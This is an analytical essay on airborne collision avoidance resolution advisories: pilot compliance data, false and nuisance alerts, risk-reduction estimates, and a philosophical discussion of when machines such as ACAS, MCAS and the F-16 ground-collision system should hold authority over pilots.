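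Stall, windshear and terrain warnings outrank an ACAS advisory for the same reason that the advisory outranks the controller's instructions. The advisory takes precedence because ACAS has the best current data on the collision threat, but it loses that precedence when an urgent warning about another danger shows that following it would be unsafe.

This reasoning only partly explains the low-height limits. The danger of descending near the ground is a good reason to withhold a "descend" RA. The case for withholding "climb" RAs depends on how many unnecessary alerts they would cause and how much those alerts would disrupt a landing. ACAS still has data on other aircraft below 900 feet, and at Washington it had enough to issue a TA. When a terrain warning silences ACAS, it gives the crew another instruction to follow, but flight 5342's crew had no such instruction.

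## When the pilot doubts the advisory or the advisory is wrong

Pilots must normally follow a resolution advisory (RA) even if they believe it is mistaken, and sometimes they are right. Many RAs turn out to have been unnecessary, and a few are orders to avoid an aircraft that isn't there. The rule can still be justified if crews who follow every RA collide less often than crews who decide which ones to follow.

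### When the crew can see the other aircraft

A pilot who has the traffic in sight may judge that the two aircraft will miss each other. Before the Überlingen collision, Germany accepted this as a reason to disregard an RA. The reason has some merit, because the pilot is using evidence that ACAS lacks. But the pilot has to be right about which aircraft he is looking at, how high it is and what it is about to do.

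It is hard for a pilot to identify the aircraft that caused an RA because the direction shown on the traffic display can be off by 30 degrees. The lights the pilot sees may belong to a different aircraft. Near Washington in 2025, the helicopter's instructor twice said he had the airliner in sight, but the NTSB concluded that he had not positively identified it.

Height is also hard to judge. Two aircraft closing as fast as those at Überlingen are about 5 nautical miles apart 25 seconds before they meet. At that distance, a 500-foot height difference is an angle of less than one degree, which a pilot can hardly estimate without a clear horizon.

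Even a pilot who has identified the right aircraft cannot tell what its crew will do next. The crew may have their own RA but still be flying level while they react to it. Over Japan in 2001, the 747's captain could see the DC-10 and thought it was flying level, but the DC-10's crew were about to descend in response to their RA.

A pilot can follow the RA while watching the traffic. If he sees a different aircraft directly in the path the RA requires, he has a better reason not to follow it, because doing so would endanger his own aircraft. Even then, he must not manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the RA.

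Crews often respond poorly to RAs at high altitude as well as low, so visual contact with the other aircraft cannot be the main explanation. Many people in aviation assume that it explains why crews ignore RAs at low altitude, where aircraft approach each other more slowly and are easier to see. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, tested this against radar recordings from core European airspace. Eight seconds after a "climb" RA, 18 per cent of the aircraft below flight level 100 had reached the required vertical speed, compared with 25 per cent of those above it and only 4 out of 28 above flight level 290. Visual contact may still explain some of the wrong-way responses, since 30 per cent of the aircraft below flight level 100 were moving opposite to the RA after eight seconds, compared with 9 per cent higher up. But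 aircraft at low altitude are often descending to land, and some of these crews may still have been pulling out of a descent.

### When the RA looks unnecessary

EUROCONTROL distinguishes nuisance RAs from false RAs. In a nuisance RA, ACAS follows its logic correctly, but the aircraft would have missed each other anyway. A false RA results from a malfunction or a false track. Above flight level 100, ICAO's limits for a nuisance RA are 2.0 nautical miles horizontally and 750 feet vertically, based on how close the aircraft would have come without ACAS.

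To apply these limits during an encounter, a pilot would have to predict where both aircraft would go if nobody responded to the RA. An investigator can work this out later from radar recordings and clearances, knowing whether anyone turned late or flew through an assigned level.

Parallel approaches show why the pilot cannot do the same. TCAS II estimates the time left by dividing distance by closing speed, which gives too high a figure if the aircraft are going to miss. Suppose they will pass half a nautical mile apart, with a relative speed of 180 knots. As they come abreast, their closing speed falls towards zero, so the estimate rises.

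| Relative distance left to the closest point | Actual time left | Estimated time left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nautical mile | 20 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 0.5 nautical miles | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 0.25 nautical miles | 5 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 0.1 nautical miles | 2 seconds | 52 seconds |

If one of the aircraft then turned towards the other, an estimate of 52 seconds would delay an RA until it was too late to help. TCAS II therefore caps the estimate when two aircraft are within 1.7 nautical miles of each other and on course to pass close by. In the example, the estimate would stay at 20 seconds. If the cap keeps the estimate below the RA threshold for that altitude, the horizontal test remains satisfied, and whether an RA follows depends only on the aircraft's heights.

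The cap, which ACAS Xa does not use, gives crews a timely RA if an aircraft turns late, but it also causes some RAs when no aircraft does. EUROCONTROL describes cases at several European airports in which aircraft on parallel approaches received coordinated RAs while about 600 feet apart vertically and one nautical mile apart horizontally. Some of the crews had to abandon their landings. Such an RA is unnecessary if both crews hold their courses but vital if one is about to turn across the other's path, and neither crew can tell which is the case when the RA sounds. Most parallel approaches produce no RA, so a crew that receives one should not assume the cap caused it.

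### When the controller says all is well

A controller might tell a crew responding to an RA that the other aircraft will level off 1,000 feet above them. The controller may be describing the clearance accurately, but is also assuming that the other crew heard it correctly and will comply. ACAS issues the RA because it has measured a vertical speed that would carry the other aircraft through that level. The crew responding to the RA have no time to find out whether the other aircraft will level off.

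Crews may rely on clearances in this way without a controller prompting them. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common belief that pilots who receive a "level off" RA often delay their response until they reach their assigned level. In one group of crews, most of them descending, 66 were responding too weakly after eight seconds, and 35 of these were flying the RA correctly four seconds later. The delay is consistent with waiting for the assigned level, but it would look the same on radar if the crews were just slow to respond.

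Waiting for the assigned level is harmless only if the other crew also fly as cleared.

### RAs against aircraft that are not there

False RAs are rare but have several causes. One is a failure of the circuit that stops an aircraft's transponder from replying to its own ACAS unit. The unit may then track its own aircraft as an intruder at the same position and height, and issue an RA to avoid it. EUROCONTROL warns that crews who follow such an RA can deviate a long way from their clearance.

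A transponder under test on the ground can also appear as an aircraft in flight if technicians set it to a realistic altitude. Military aircraft with older transponders may reply at almost the same moment when flying in formation, so their messages overlap and the receiving unit decodes a wrong altitude.

Both false and genuine RAs can come with little or no warning. An RA caused by self-tracking, for instance, comes without a traffic advisory (TA) beforehand. In European simulations of encounters with unequipped aircraft, TCAS II failed to give a TA at least five seconds before the RA in 71 cases, and ACAS Xa in 104. A crew that dismissed every abrupt RA would therefore dismiss some genuine ones. EUROCONTROL tells crews to follow an RA even if they suspect it is false, and to report it so that engineers can look for the fault.

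### Threats that produce no RA, or the wrong one

ACAS cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder. If the transponder works but does not report altitude, ACAS can issue a TA but not an RA, because it cannot determine whether climbing or descending would help. The absence of an alert is therefore weak evidence that the way is clear, and pilots still have to look out for other aircraft and follow their clearances.

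A false altitude can do more harm than a missing one. Suppose another aircraft is 300 feet below, but its transponder reports that it is 300 feet above. ACAS would tend to order a descent, towards the other aircraft. The controller would see the same false altitude, so his advice would be no better. The crew might correctly see that the aircraft was below them, but they would have no indication of whether the reported altitude was false or they had misjudged the height themselves.

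Sometimes the problem is the crew's own equipment or settings. EUROCONTROL estimated from radar data that about 0.6 per cent of flights above flight level 100 operated in TA-only mode, mostly because crews had selected the wrong mode, and that about 1.4 per cent of flights in core European airspace had TCAS II out of service. A crew can easily miss the wrong setting because TA-only mode still displays surrounding traffic.

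Interference with satellite navigation has become another source of error. Jamming blocks the satellite signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones that mislead the aircraft about its position. Many aircraft broadcast that position to others through ADS-B. TCAS II and ACAS Xa both check these broadcasts against their own interrogations of other aircraft's transponders, and TCAS II uses the broadcasts only to interrogate less often. EUROCONTROL therefore expects jamming or spoofing to trigger unnecessary RAs only rarely. ACAS sXu, a version for small unmanned aircraft, is more exposed because it relies on ADS-B as a primary source.

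For airliners, the indirect effect may matter more. Jamming or spoofing can set off a false terrain warning even when the aircraft is cruising far above any terrain. The false warning automatically silences ACAS, just as a genuine one would, even if the crew realise there is no terrain nearby. Ranking terrain warnings above RAs is sound if the terrain warnings are usually correct, but it allows a fault in satellite navigation to disable a collision warning that barely depends on satellite navigation.

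### How much ACAS reduces the risk of collision

Researchers measure the benefit of ACAS with the risk ratio:

risk ratio = collision risk with ACAS ÷ collision risk without ACAS

A ratio of 0 per cent would mean that ACAS eliminated the risk, and 100 per cent would mean that it made no difference. The remaining risk consists of unresolved collisions, which would have happened without ACAS and which it fails to prevent, and induced collisions, which the RA causes between aircraft that would otherwise have missed each other.

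Suppose that 100 collisions would occur over some long period without ACAS. If ACAS prevents 85 of them but causes 5 others, 20 collisions remain, and the risk ratio is 20 per cent. The ratio would be the same if ACAS prevented 80 and caused none. It already counts induced collisions, the kind a pilot fears an RA could cause by sending him into another aircraft. A low ratio therefore means that ACAS prevents far more collisions than it causes.

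Published estimates range from a threefold to a 25-fold reduction in risk, largely because they answer different questions.

| What the estimate covers | Reduction in risk | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft with ACAS, both crews following their RAs | 25-fold | 4% |
| The logic of TCAS II version 7.1, without faults in detecting traffic | About 20-fold | 4.9% |
| ACAS as a whole in European operations | About fivefold | About 20% |
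| Fitting TCAS II to one aircraft, whatever the others carry | More than threefold | Below 33% |

The fivefold estimate comes from EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Post-implementation Safety Case* (2011). It is the most useful of the four for judging the rule in practice, because it covers crews and procedures as well as the logic. It describes European traffic at the end of 2008, with TCAS II version 7.0 on all the aircraft that had to carry it. The safety case assumes, without testing, that ordinary design and maintenance rules keep the equipment airworthy.

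It also rests mainly on prediction. EUROCONTROL acknowledged that it had little direct statistical evidence from real operations because mid-air collisions are too rare. Katz (2025) plots their worldwide rate as a ten-year average, on a scale that ends at one collision per ten million flight hours. At that rate, the European radar recordings, which cover about 9 million flight hours, would be expected to contain fewer than one collision. Researchers therefore cannot compare collision counts with and without ACAS, and have to model what would have happened.

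The estimate may also now be too high or too low. Version 7.1 has since improved the logic, but EUROCONTROL warned that the benefit could shrink over time as crews responded less consistently to RAs. Pilots' responses affect TCAS II's performance more than any other single factor.

ACAS Xa may be less vulnerable to this problem. In a European validation study, its logic reduced the risk ratio from 4.9 per cent to between 3.7 and 4.2 per cent when crews followed their RAs. When one crew did not, ACAS Xa was about 47 per cent safer than TCAS II. It also issued 638 RAs over 12 million simulated flight hours, compared with 1,624 for TCAS II, and fewer RAs would give pilots fewer reasons to dismiss one as a nuisance. However, TCAS II was more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet if both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system. ACAS Xa also issued no RA in 15 per cent of very close encounters,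 compared with 3 per cent for TCAS II. According to EUROCONTROL, those encounters involved aircraft converging very slowly, and simulations showed no loss of safety from the missing RAs.

### Why crews should follow RAs that are probably unnecessary

A crew can be right to follow an RA that is very unlikely to be needed, because following an unnecessary RA usually does far less harm than a collision. Comparing the expected harm of following the RA with that of ignoring it shows how unlikely the need can be.

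Let *p* be the probability that the aircraft will collide if the crew ignore the RA, and *R* the fraction of that risk that remains if they follow it. Let *C* be the cost of a collision and *c* the cost of the manoeuvre. Following the RA has the lower expected cost if

*p* × (1 − *R*) × *C* > *c*

As an invented example, suppose that only one RA in 1,000 would end in a collision if ignored, that following RAs removes 80 per cent of the risk, and that a manoeuvre does one unit of harm and a collision 100,000. If crews ignore 1,000 RAs, the expected harm is 100,000 units. If they follow all of them, it is 21,000 units, with 20,000 from the remaining collision risk and 1,000 from the manoeuvres. Following the RAs cuts the expected harm by nearly four-fifths, even though 999 of the 1,000 were unnecessary.

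A pilot who ignores only the RAs he judges unnecessary can do worse than one who follows every RA, even if his judgement is good. Suppose he recognises 95 per cent of the unnecessary RAs and wrongly dismisses only 5 per cent of the necessary ones. In every 1,000 RAs, he avoids about 950 manoeuvres, but his mistakes raise the expected collision harm from 20,000 to 24,000 units. With these numbers, he does better than a pilot who follows every RA only if he wrongly dismisses less than about 1.2 per cent of the necessary ones.

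This comparison assumes that the manoeuvre does little harm. If RAs often injured passengers or pushed aircraft into new conflicts, *c* would rise and the case for following every RA would weaken. The remaining risk *R* also varies between encounters, and the European ratio of 20 per cent cannot simply be used as its value, because that ratio includes encounters in which crews responded badly. *R* could, in principle, differ from the average for a crew with strong evidence that a particular RA is wrong, but the visual impressions and assurances available in the last half-minute are seldom that strong.

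### How often crews follow their RAs

Michalski and Drozdowski collected radar data over 12 months and examined 1,176 first RAs that lasted at least eight seconds. They excluded shorter ones because the pilot might not have had time to respond. They also could not assess 144 "monitor vertical speed" RAs, because the messages sent to the ground do not include the speed limits that these RAs set.

They then measured compliance in two ways. Method A follows IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance*, guidance by the airline trade association and EUROCONTROL. It compares the aircraft's vertical speed at fixed times with the speed the RA requires. Method B also considers how the aircraft was moving when the RA began. It allows the pilot five seconds to react and a vertical acceleration of a quarter of gravity. It counts an RA as followed if the aircraft is changing its vertical speed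 as it should, even if it has not reached the required speed.

| Response after eight seconds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24%, including no response | 31% |
| No response | Not counted separately | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |
| RAs assessed | 1,032 | 894 |

The largest difference is in the opposite responses, and it comes from "level off" RAs. They account for 315 of the 348 responses that Method A classed as opposite, and for none of the nine in Method B's total. Aircraft in this group were climbing or descending at an average of more than 2,100 feet a minute when they received the RA. If a pilot climbing at that rate reacts after five seconds and then slows the climb at a quarter of gravity, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet a minute eight seconds after the RA. Method A can count this as an opposite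 response, although the pilot has responded exactly as ACAS is designed for.

Method A shows better compliance when crews have more time to respond. Among RAs that lasted at least 12 seconds, crews had followed 55 per cent and opposed 17 per cent by the twelfth second. Michalski and Drozdowski think that Method A may count too many responses as opposite, but they want recorded data from the aircraft before deciding which method is better. Method B seems fairer for judging whether pilots disobey RAs, since it measures what the pilot changed and not only what the aircraft was doing.

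Method B's average of 55 per cent is still low, and results were worse for the most demanding orders. On "climb" and "descend" RAs, crews followed 31 per cent, responded too weakly to 39 per cent, did not respond to 23 per cent and moved in the opposite direction in 3 per cent. The figures are lower still for aircraft in level flight, as both were at Überlingen. Of 38 such crews given an order to climb or descend, two followed it correctly and 24 had not responded after eight seconds. The sample is small, but these crews only had to begin a manoeuvre, not reverse one.

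Later RAs in an encounter call for quicker responses. After an initial RA, 29 crews received a further order to climb or descend, which sometimes reversed the first. Under Method A, 18 of them responded too weakly or in the wrong direction. When ACAS weakened an RA instead, crews often kept climbing or descending faster than they should have, perhaps to be sure of missing the other aircraft.

An earlier EUROCONTROL study found higher compliance. Fortune (2015) reported that about 25 per cent of pilots in a sample of more than 800 flights failed to take the correct evasive action, rising to 36 per cent for follow-up alarms. The difference from the later study does not show that compliance fell, because the two studies did not use the same definitions and timing.

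### Why published figures range from 38 to 58.7 per cent

Airbus's *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* cites an April 2021 EUROCONTROL study that found crews responded correctly to 58.7 per cent of RAs. OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for people in flight operations, reported that crews flew 38 per cent of RAs correctly and that 34 per cent of aircraft moved in the wrong direction. Both sets of figures come from editions of the same EUROCONTROL study.

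OPSGROUP's numbers are the Method A results for all aircraft. The study's first edition, published in October 2020, contained only that method. Drozdowski and Michalski also reported in *What's Going On Up There?* that crews had followed 38 per cent of RAs, and they combined the weak and opposite responses into a figure of 58 per cent.

Airbus's numbers appear to be Method B results for airlines alone. In the 2022 edition, airline crews followed 59 per cent of their RAs, responded too weakly to 29.5 per cent, and gave no response, an opposite response or an excessive one to the remaining 11.5 per cent. Airbus gives 58.7, 29.8 and 11.5 per cent for the same three groups. Business aircraft crews followed only 40 per cent of their RAs, which helps bring the average for all operators down to 55 per cent.

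The two accounts use essentially the same radar recordings but apply different definitions to partly different groups of aircraft, so they do not show an improvement between 2020 and 2021.

The figures also don't show how many collisions poor compliance might cause. In the study's close encounters, crews who followed a "climb" RA cleared the other aircraft by an average of 625 feet vertically, compared with 297 feet for crews who did not respond. But these averages come from only two and 17 crews respectively, and the encounters differed in other ways. FlightGlobal reported that EUROCONTROL admitted the study was "not well placed" to determine whether safety had suffered, and that international associations of pilots and controllers found the trend of non-compliance "alarming". The weak and missing responses to "climb" and "descend" RAs support that concern better than the claim that a third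 of crews fly the wrong way does.

The radar study did not investigate why crews responded badly. Doubt about the RA is one possible reason, but some crews misunderstand the order. Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* describes an Airbus A319 pilot who climbed much faster after receiving "adjust vertical speed", an older RA that required a slower climb. ACAS now announces "level off" in such cases.

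Training is another likely weakness. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, airlines train the less common RAs that take one aircraft through the other's altitude only about 30 per cent of the time, and about 5 per cent of pilots who had been involved in a failure to follow an RA reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. A pilot who accepts the rule may still respond too gently if he has rarely practised the manoeuvre.

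### Autopilots that fly the RA

Airbus has a function that lets the autopilot fly an RA. It arms automatically when a TA sounds. If an RA follows, the autopilot steers towards a vertical speed 200 feet a minute inside the range the RA permits, which is about 1,700 feet a minute for an ordinary "climb" RA. The pilot can take over at any time, or fly by hand using guidance bars on the display. After "clear of conflict", the aircraft returns at 1,000 feet a minute towards the altitude the crew had selected.

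The function addresses slow and weak responses, the most common failures in the radar data. It should also limit excessive responses, which can carry an aircraft into conflict with others nearby. It does not help with a false RA, because the autopilot will fly that as accurately as a correct one unless the pilot intervenes. A pilot who doubts a correct RA can still disconnect the autopilot.

Pilots seem willing to let the autopilot fly RAs. In an analysis of more than 130,000 flights by A350 and A380 aircraft, Airbus found that crews kept the autopilot on during 91 per cent of RAs. Airbus did not report how accurately those aircraft followed their RAs, or compare them with aircraft flown by hand. Airbus also sells the function, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

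The European radar study offers only an indirect comparison. Under Method B, A320-family aircraft followed 61 per cent of their RAs, compared with 54 per cent for the Boeing 737-800 and 737-900. For "climb" and "descend" RAs, the figures were 29 per cent for the Airbus aircraft and 36 per cent for the Boeings. Michalski and Drozdowski found no clear difference between the two manufacturers. Embraer's regional jets, which don't have Airbus's function, followed 72 per cent of their RAs.

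These figures are weak evidence about the autopilot function, because the study did not separate Airbus aircraft with the function from those without it. Airbus has installed it on all A350s and A380s and, by default, on new A320-family aircraft since February 2017. But when Airbus surveyed the A320 and A330 fleets in service, only slightly more than 30 per cent of the aircraft had it switched on. Any improvement on the aircraft using it could easily disappear in an average for the whole family.

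A better test would use flight recorder data to compare aircraft of the same type with and without the function. The recorders would show exactly when each RA began and how the aircraft responded. Airlines fly both kinds of aircraft and could supply the data, but logistical, commercial and legal obstacles generally keep it from outside researchers.

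## Whether authority should follow information rather than human or machine status

The reasons for following an RA over a controller are coordination, fresh data and speed. They would apply equally if a person in the cockpit worked out the RA, or if a computer on the ground issued the clearances. This suggests that authority over a given decision, for a given period, should go to the party whose information is current, relevant and shared with the others who must act, whether that party is human or machine.

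The argument for the principle runs as follows:

1. Sometimes people have to act before everyone involved can pool what they know.
2. One party then has the facts that matter, while the others get them late or not at all.
3. That party can tell everyone who must act what to do, early enough for their actions to fit together.
4. People will therefore usually do better by following that party than by following anyone else or deciding for themselves.
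5. This is true whether the party is a human or a machine.
6. Authority over the decision should therefore go to that party until the others have caught up.

People and systems can share only the data that others need. For example, ACAS units send each other only a restriction on direction, which is enough to keep two crews from moving the same way.

The argument has a gap, because a party with the right facts may still decide badly.

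### Information, competence, authority and responsibility

Information is the evidence a party has when a decision is due, and competence is the ability to use it to decide well. Authority is the power to decide what others must do. Responsibility means having to answer for the result.

Information, authority and responsibility often belong to different people. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's navigator had the right information when he called out that the other aircraft would pass beneath them, but he had no authority over the flight path. The controller was giving orders based on an out-of-date radar picture. The instructor in command was responsible for the aircraft and had to choose between two orders he could not check.

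Today's rule divides them as follows while an RA is in force.

| | ACAS | Pilot | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Distance, heights and vertical speeds, and any restriction from the other unit | State of the aircraft, other warnings, view outside | Clearances, surrounding traffic, radar data some seconds old |
| Competence | Choosing a vertical manoeuvre that avoids the other aircraft | Flying the manoeuvre and recognising when it is unsafe | Planning the paths of many aircraft |
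| Authority | Vertical speed | Everything the RA leaves open, and stopping an RA manoeuvre that endangers the aircraft | Earlier clearances, where they are compatible with the RA |
| Responsibility | None | The safety of the aircraft | Other traffic, except for separation from the aircraft that has left its clearance |

Responsibility does not move to ACAS along with authority, because a machine cannot answer for a bad order, though the people who designed, approved and maintained it can. The pilot is responsible for following the RA promptly and accurately, but it would be unfair to blame him for an error in the RA that he had no time to find. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) similarly argues that if any operator had too little time to decide and act, it may be unwise to hold him responsible just because he formally had all the authority.

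### How an order can replace the pilot's own reasons

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. Joseph Raz was a legal philosopher, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) summarises his answer, which has three parts:

- A directive normally has authority over you if you are likely to act better, by the reasons that already apply to you, when you treat it as binding than when you try to follow those reasons directly.
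- The directive should be based on reasons that already apply to you.
- The directive then replaces those reasons. You do not add it to them and weigh the total.

Suppose a pilot has an RA to climb while the controller is telling him to descend. He could weigh the two instructions as evidence, along with how certain the controller sounds, how high the lights outside seem to be and what the traffic display shows. This takes time, and ACAS allows him only five seconds to react. He might also count the same evidence twice. The altitude on the display is not an independent reason to doubt the RA, because it comes from the transponder replies that ACAS has already used to choose the RA. The controller's tone is not evidence about height, but at Überlingen the controller's second, more urgent order ended the crew's argument.

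On Raz's account, a pilot should follow an RA instead of deciding for himself whether to climb if he would avoid more collisions by following every RA than by weighing each one. Following the RA helps him do what he already has reason to do, which is avoid a collision.

A directive may replace only some of a person's reasons for acting. In the Encyclopedia's example, a manager's instructions settle how an employee should do a job, but the employee can still object that the job is dangerous or immoral. Similarly, an RA settles how to avoid the other aircraft, but not what to do about a stall or a ridge.

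Some philosophers object that it is irrational to follow a rule while ignoring the facts of the particular case. But if the pilot must first check whether his case is an exception, he has to weigh reasons again. Raz replies that exceptions should be made only in clear cases, so that people need not deliberate every time. The main exceptions to following an RA fit this reply well, because stall, windshear and terrain hazards have their own alarms, so the pilot does not have to look for a reason to depart from the RA.

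Raz also accepts that in some matters, such as choosing friends, deciding for yourself can be more important than deciding well. That doesn't seem to apply to a pilot, who gains nothing of comparable value by choosing his own escape manoeuvre and whose passengers bear the risk.

### Whether a machine can have authority in this sense

Raz's test concerns the effect of following a directive, so it seems to apply equally to machines and people. Other philosophers think authority requires more. Stephen Darwall imagines a financial adviser whose client would do better by following every instruction. The client may be foolish to ignore this advice but does not owe the adviser obedience. David Enoch holds that someone exercising authority must intend to give another person a reason to act, which ACAS cannot do.

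A pilot has no duty to ACAS itself either. He has duties to his passengers and the other crew, and the law requires him to meet them by following the RA. The authority therefore belongs to the lawmakers, who have used it to make a machine's output binding for about half a minute.

Raz compared following an authority to relying on a technical device, in a passage quoted in Kirby's *The Service Conception* (2017). People who do either still use their own judgement to decide that the authority or device is worth following. A pilot can make that judgement about ACAS in training and does not have to repeat it during the encounter.

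That judgement needs a basis, and in another passage that Kirby quotes, Raz says that an authority's legitimacy must be "knowable to its subjects", because otherwise they would follow the right authority only by luck. Kirby finds that other parts of Raz's work conflict with this, so it is unclear whether Raz consistently required it. Either way, there is a practical reason for the requirement in a safety system, because a crew with no grounds for trusting the machine may hesitate at a critical moment.

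### The engineers' disagreement about command

Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA report, argues that the human operator must be in command. The pilot bears ultimate responsibility for the flight, and American regulations give him almost unlimited authority so that he can fulfil it. Charles Billings derives several requirements from this:

- The pilot must be actively involved and have enough information to command.
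- The pilot must be able to monitor the automated systems, which must therefore behave predictably.
- The automated systems must also monitor the pilot, because people fail too.
- Pilots and automated systems must each have information about what the other intends to do.

Billings defends the human role on the grounds that people are good at picking out a signal from noise, reasoning under uncertainty and coping with failures that no designer foresaw, such as the engine failure that crippled a United Airlines DC-10 near Sioux City in 1989.

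He says automation must perform tasks so urgent that humans may be unable to perform them effectively. He also credits ground proximity warnings with a sharp fall in crashes into terrain after airlines introduced them in 1975. But those warnings and the collision avoidance systems of his time only alerted pilots.

The RA rule satisfies some of Billings's requirements better than others. The pilot flies the manoeuvre, or monitors the autopilot that flies it, and can stop if it endangers the aircraft. But the pilot is not, in any ordinary sense, in command of whether to climb or descend. ACAS is also designed to work without information about the pilot's intentions.

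Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, who study how people and automated systems share control, question whether a machine should do nothing when a person is acting too late or making an obvious mistake. In one of their driving examples, the car in front brakes hard and a distracted driver does not react. In the other, a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster vehicle approaching from behind. They ask whether the computer should only warn the driver or should itself brake or block the steering.

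The human strengths Billings describes matter most in situations that nobody anticipated. Inagaki and Sheridan describe situations that designers can anticipate but in which a person has little time to respond. Most RAs occur in situations like these, although a mistaken RA may result from a fault that only a person could recognise.

### How the model compares a warning with an action

In the braking case, the computer intervenes only if it first judges that the traffic situation is dangerous and then judges that the driver is not already braking. In the lane-change case, it first looks for signs that the driver is about to change lanes, then judges whether that would be dangerous.

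Inagaki and Sheridan allow for mistakes in both judgements and assume that they occur independently. They also assume that the computer can reliably give a warning or apply the brakes once it decides to. In simpler notation than theirs, let:

- *d* be the probability that the computer recognises a real danger
- *m* be the probability that it notices that the driver is not braking
- *a* be the probability that it detects an intended lane change
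- *r*, *w* and *s* be the probabilities that the driver responds properly to a braking warning, a lane-change warning and a stiffened steering wheel

| Intervention when the danger is real | Probability of preventing the accident |
|---|---|
| Warning to brake | *d* × *m* × *r* |
| Automatic braking | *d* × *m* |
| Warning against changing lanes | *a* × *d* × *w* |
| Stiffer steering wheel, which the driver can overpower | *a* × *d* × *s* |
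| Blocking the lane change completely | *a* × *d* |

Automatic action prevents more accidents than a warning because it does not depend on the driver's response. If *d* is 0.95, *m* is 1 and *r* is 0.7, a warning prevents 66.5 per cent of the accidents and automatic braking prevents 95 per cent.

But the computer may also detect a danger that does not exist. This is equally likely whether it responds with a warning or an action, but a needless warning is annoying and may reduce the driver's trust, while needless braking could cause a rear-end collision. The model gives the probability of a false intervention but does not include a comparison of its harm with the accidents prevented.

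Suppose there are a million situations in which the driver is not braking, and 100 of them are dangerous. With the probabilities above, automatic braking prevents 95 accidents and warnings prevent 66.5, a difference of 28.5. If the computer wrongly detects danger in one safe situation out of 10,000, it also brakes needlessly about 100 times. Automatic braking is still better if those needless stops are usually harmless, but it would be much worse than a warning if each one were as bad as an accident.

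In this model, an RA is a warning because a person usually has to act on it. The rule that pilots must follow RAs is meant to raise *r* without taking the controls away from them. The low compliance in European radar data shows that the rule does not raise *r* enough. Airbus's autopilot function flies the RA automatically, but the pilot can still take over, as with the stiffened steering wheel.

Inagaki and colleagues also tested the two approaches in a driving simulator. Drivers accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept a system that blocked their lane change, although it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want. That might help explain why an RA is harder to follow when the controller has just told the crew to do the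 opposite. At Überlingen, the Boeing's RA called for a manoeuvre its crew had not considered, while the Tupolev's RA required its crew to abandon one they were starting. The comparison is only suggestive, because the simulator's computer never made a mistake and the drivers had no controller.

### A machine with authority and false data: MCAS

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to make the plane handle more like earlier 737s at a steep angle to the airflow. If a sensor showed this angle was too high, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down.

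MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor in use gave a falsely high reading. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The reading that MCAS used was current and relevant but wrong, so the principle must also require accurate information. With that requirement added, however, one could say after any accident that the machine lacked good information and that the principle still holds. The principle is useful only if designers apply it beforehand, by asking what the machine will do when its data are false. MCAS failed that test before either flight, because one bad reading was enough to trigger it and the software did not compare that reading with the second sensor's.

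MCAS's needless interventions were also far more dangerous than a false warning. The same bad reading set off the stall warning on the captain's side, which distracted the crews but did not move the aircraft. In terms of Inagaki and Sheridan's model, a false intervention by MCAS could do as much harm as the accident it was meant to prevent.

Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors, act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and leave the pilots enough control to overcome it.

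ACAS has a similar weakness when another aircraft's transponder reports a false altitude. An RA is brief and calls for a gentle manoeuvre, which usually limits the damage but does not make the altitude more reliable.

### A machine that takes control at the last moment: the F-16

The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on its F-16 fighters in 2014. The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If waiting any longer would make a crash likely, it rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up, then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override it.

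In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. The system recovered the aircraft while his instructor, flying nearby, was radioing him to recover. The instructor also had the right information, but he could act on it only through the unconscious pilot.

This case supports letting a machine take control even though it doesn't always have better information about the ground than the pilot. A fighter pilot flying low in daylight may know exactly where the next ridge is. The designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and avoiding a crash third. The system waits until an alert pilot would normally have pulled up, so a pilot's failure to respond by then is evidence that something is wrong.

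Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting also reduces false interventions, because the computer has more time to collect data. A warning has to come earlier, since the person needs time to react. An automatic system on an airliner would also have to act earlier than the F-16's, because an airliner cannot pull up as sharply, and at that point it is harder to tell whether the crew have the situation under control.

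The F-16 system does not have to coordinate its decision with another party because terrain is stationary, but ACAS does because half of the outcome may depend on another aircraft's crew.

### What ACAS needs besides good information

ACAS meets six further conditions that help justify its authority. A few cases show what can go wrong when each one is missing, but they don't prove that all six are necessary.

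Giving authority to whoever has the better information works only if everyone shares a fixed aim. Both crews and the controller want the aircraft to miss each other, and both ACAS units are designed to make that happen. If their aims conflicted, better information would only help one party work against the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related problem for Raz's account. George, an opponent of the Nazis, agrees to run one of their chemical weapons factories because he would do it badly and so slow production. Following their orders helps him do what he has reason to do, but it seems perverse to say that the Nazis have authority over him. The aim must also stay fixed. If airlines could make ACAS save fuel as well as prevent collisions, a pilot could no longer assume that an order to descend was the safest choice.

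ACAS can order only changes in vertical speed, for which its data are good enough. To order turns, TCAS II would have to rely on its poor directional data. A wider choice of actions would also make the system harder to test and its orders harder for controllers to plan around.

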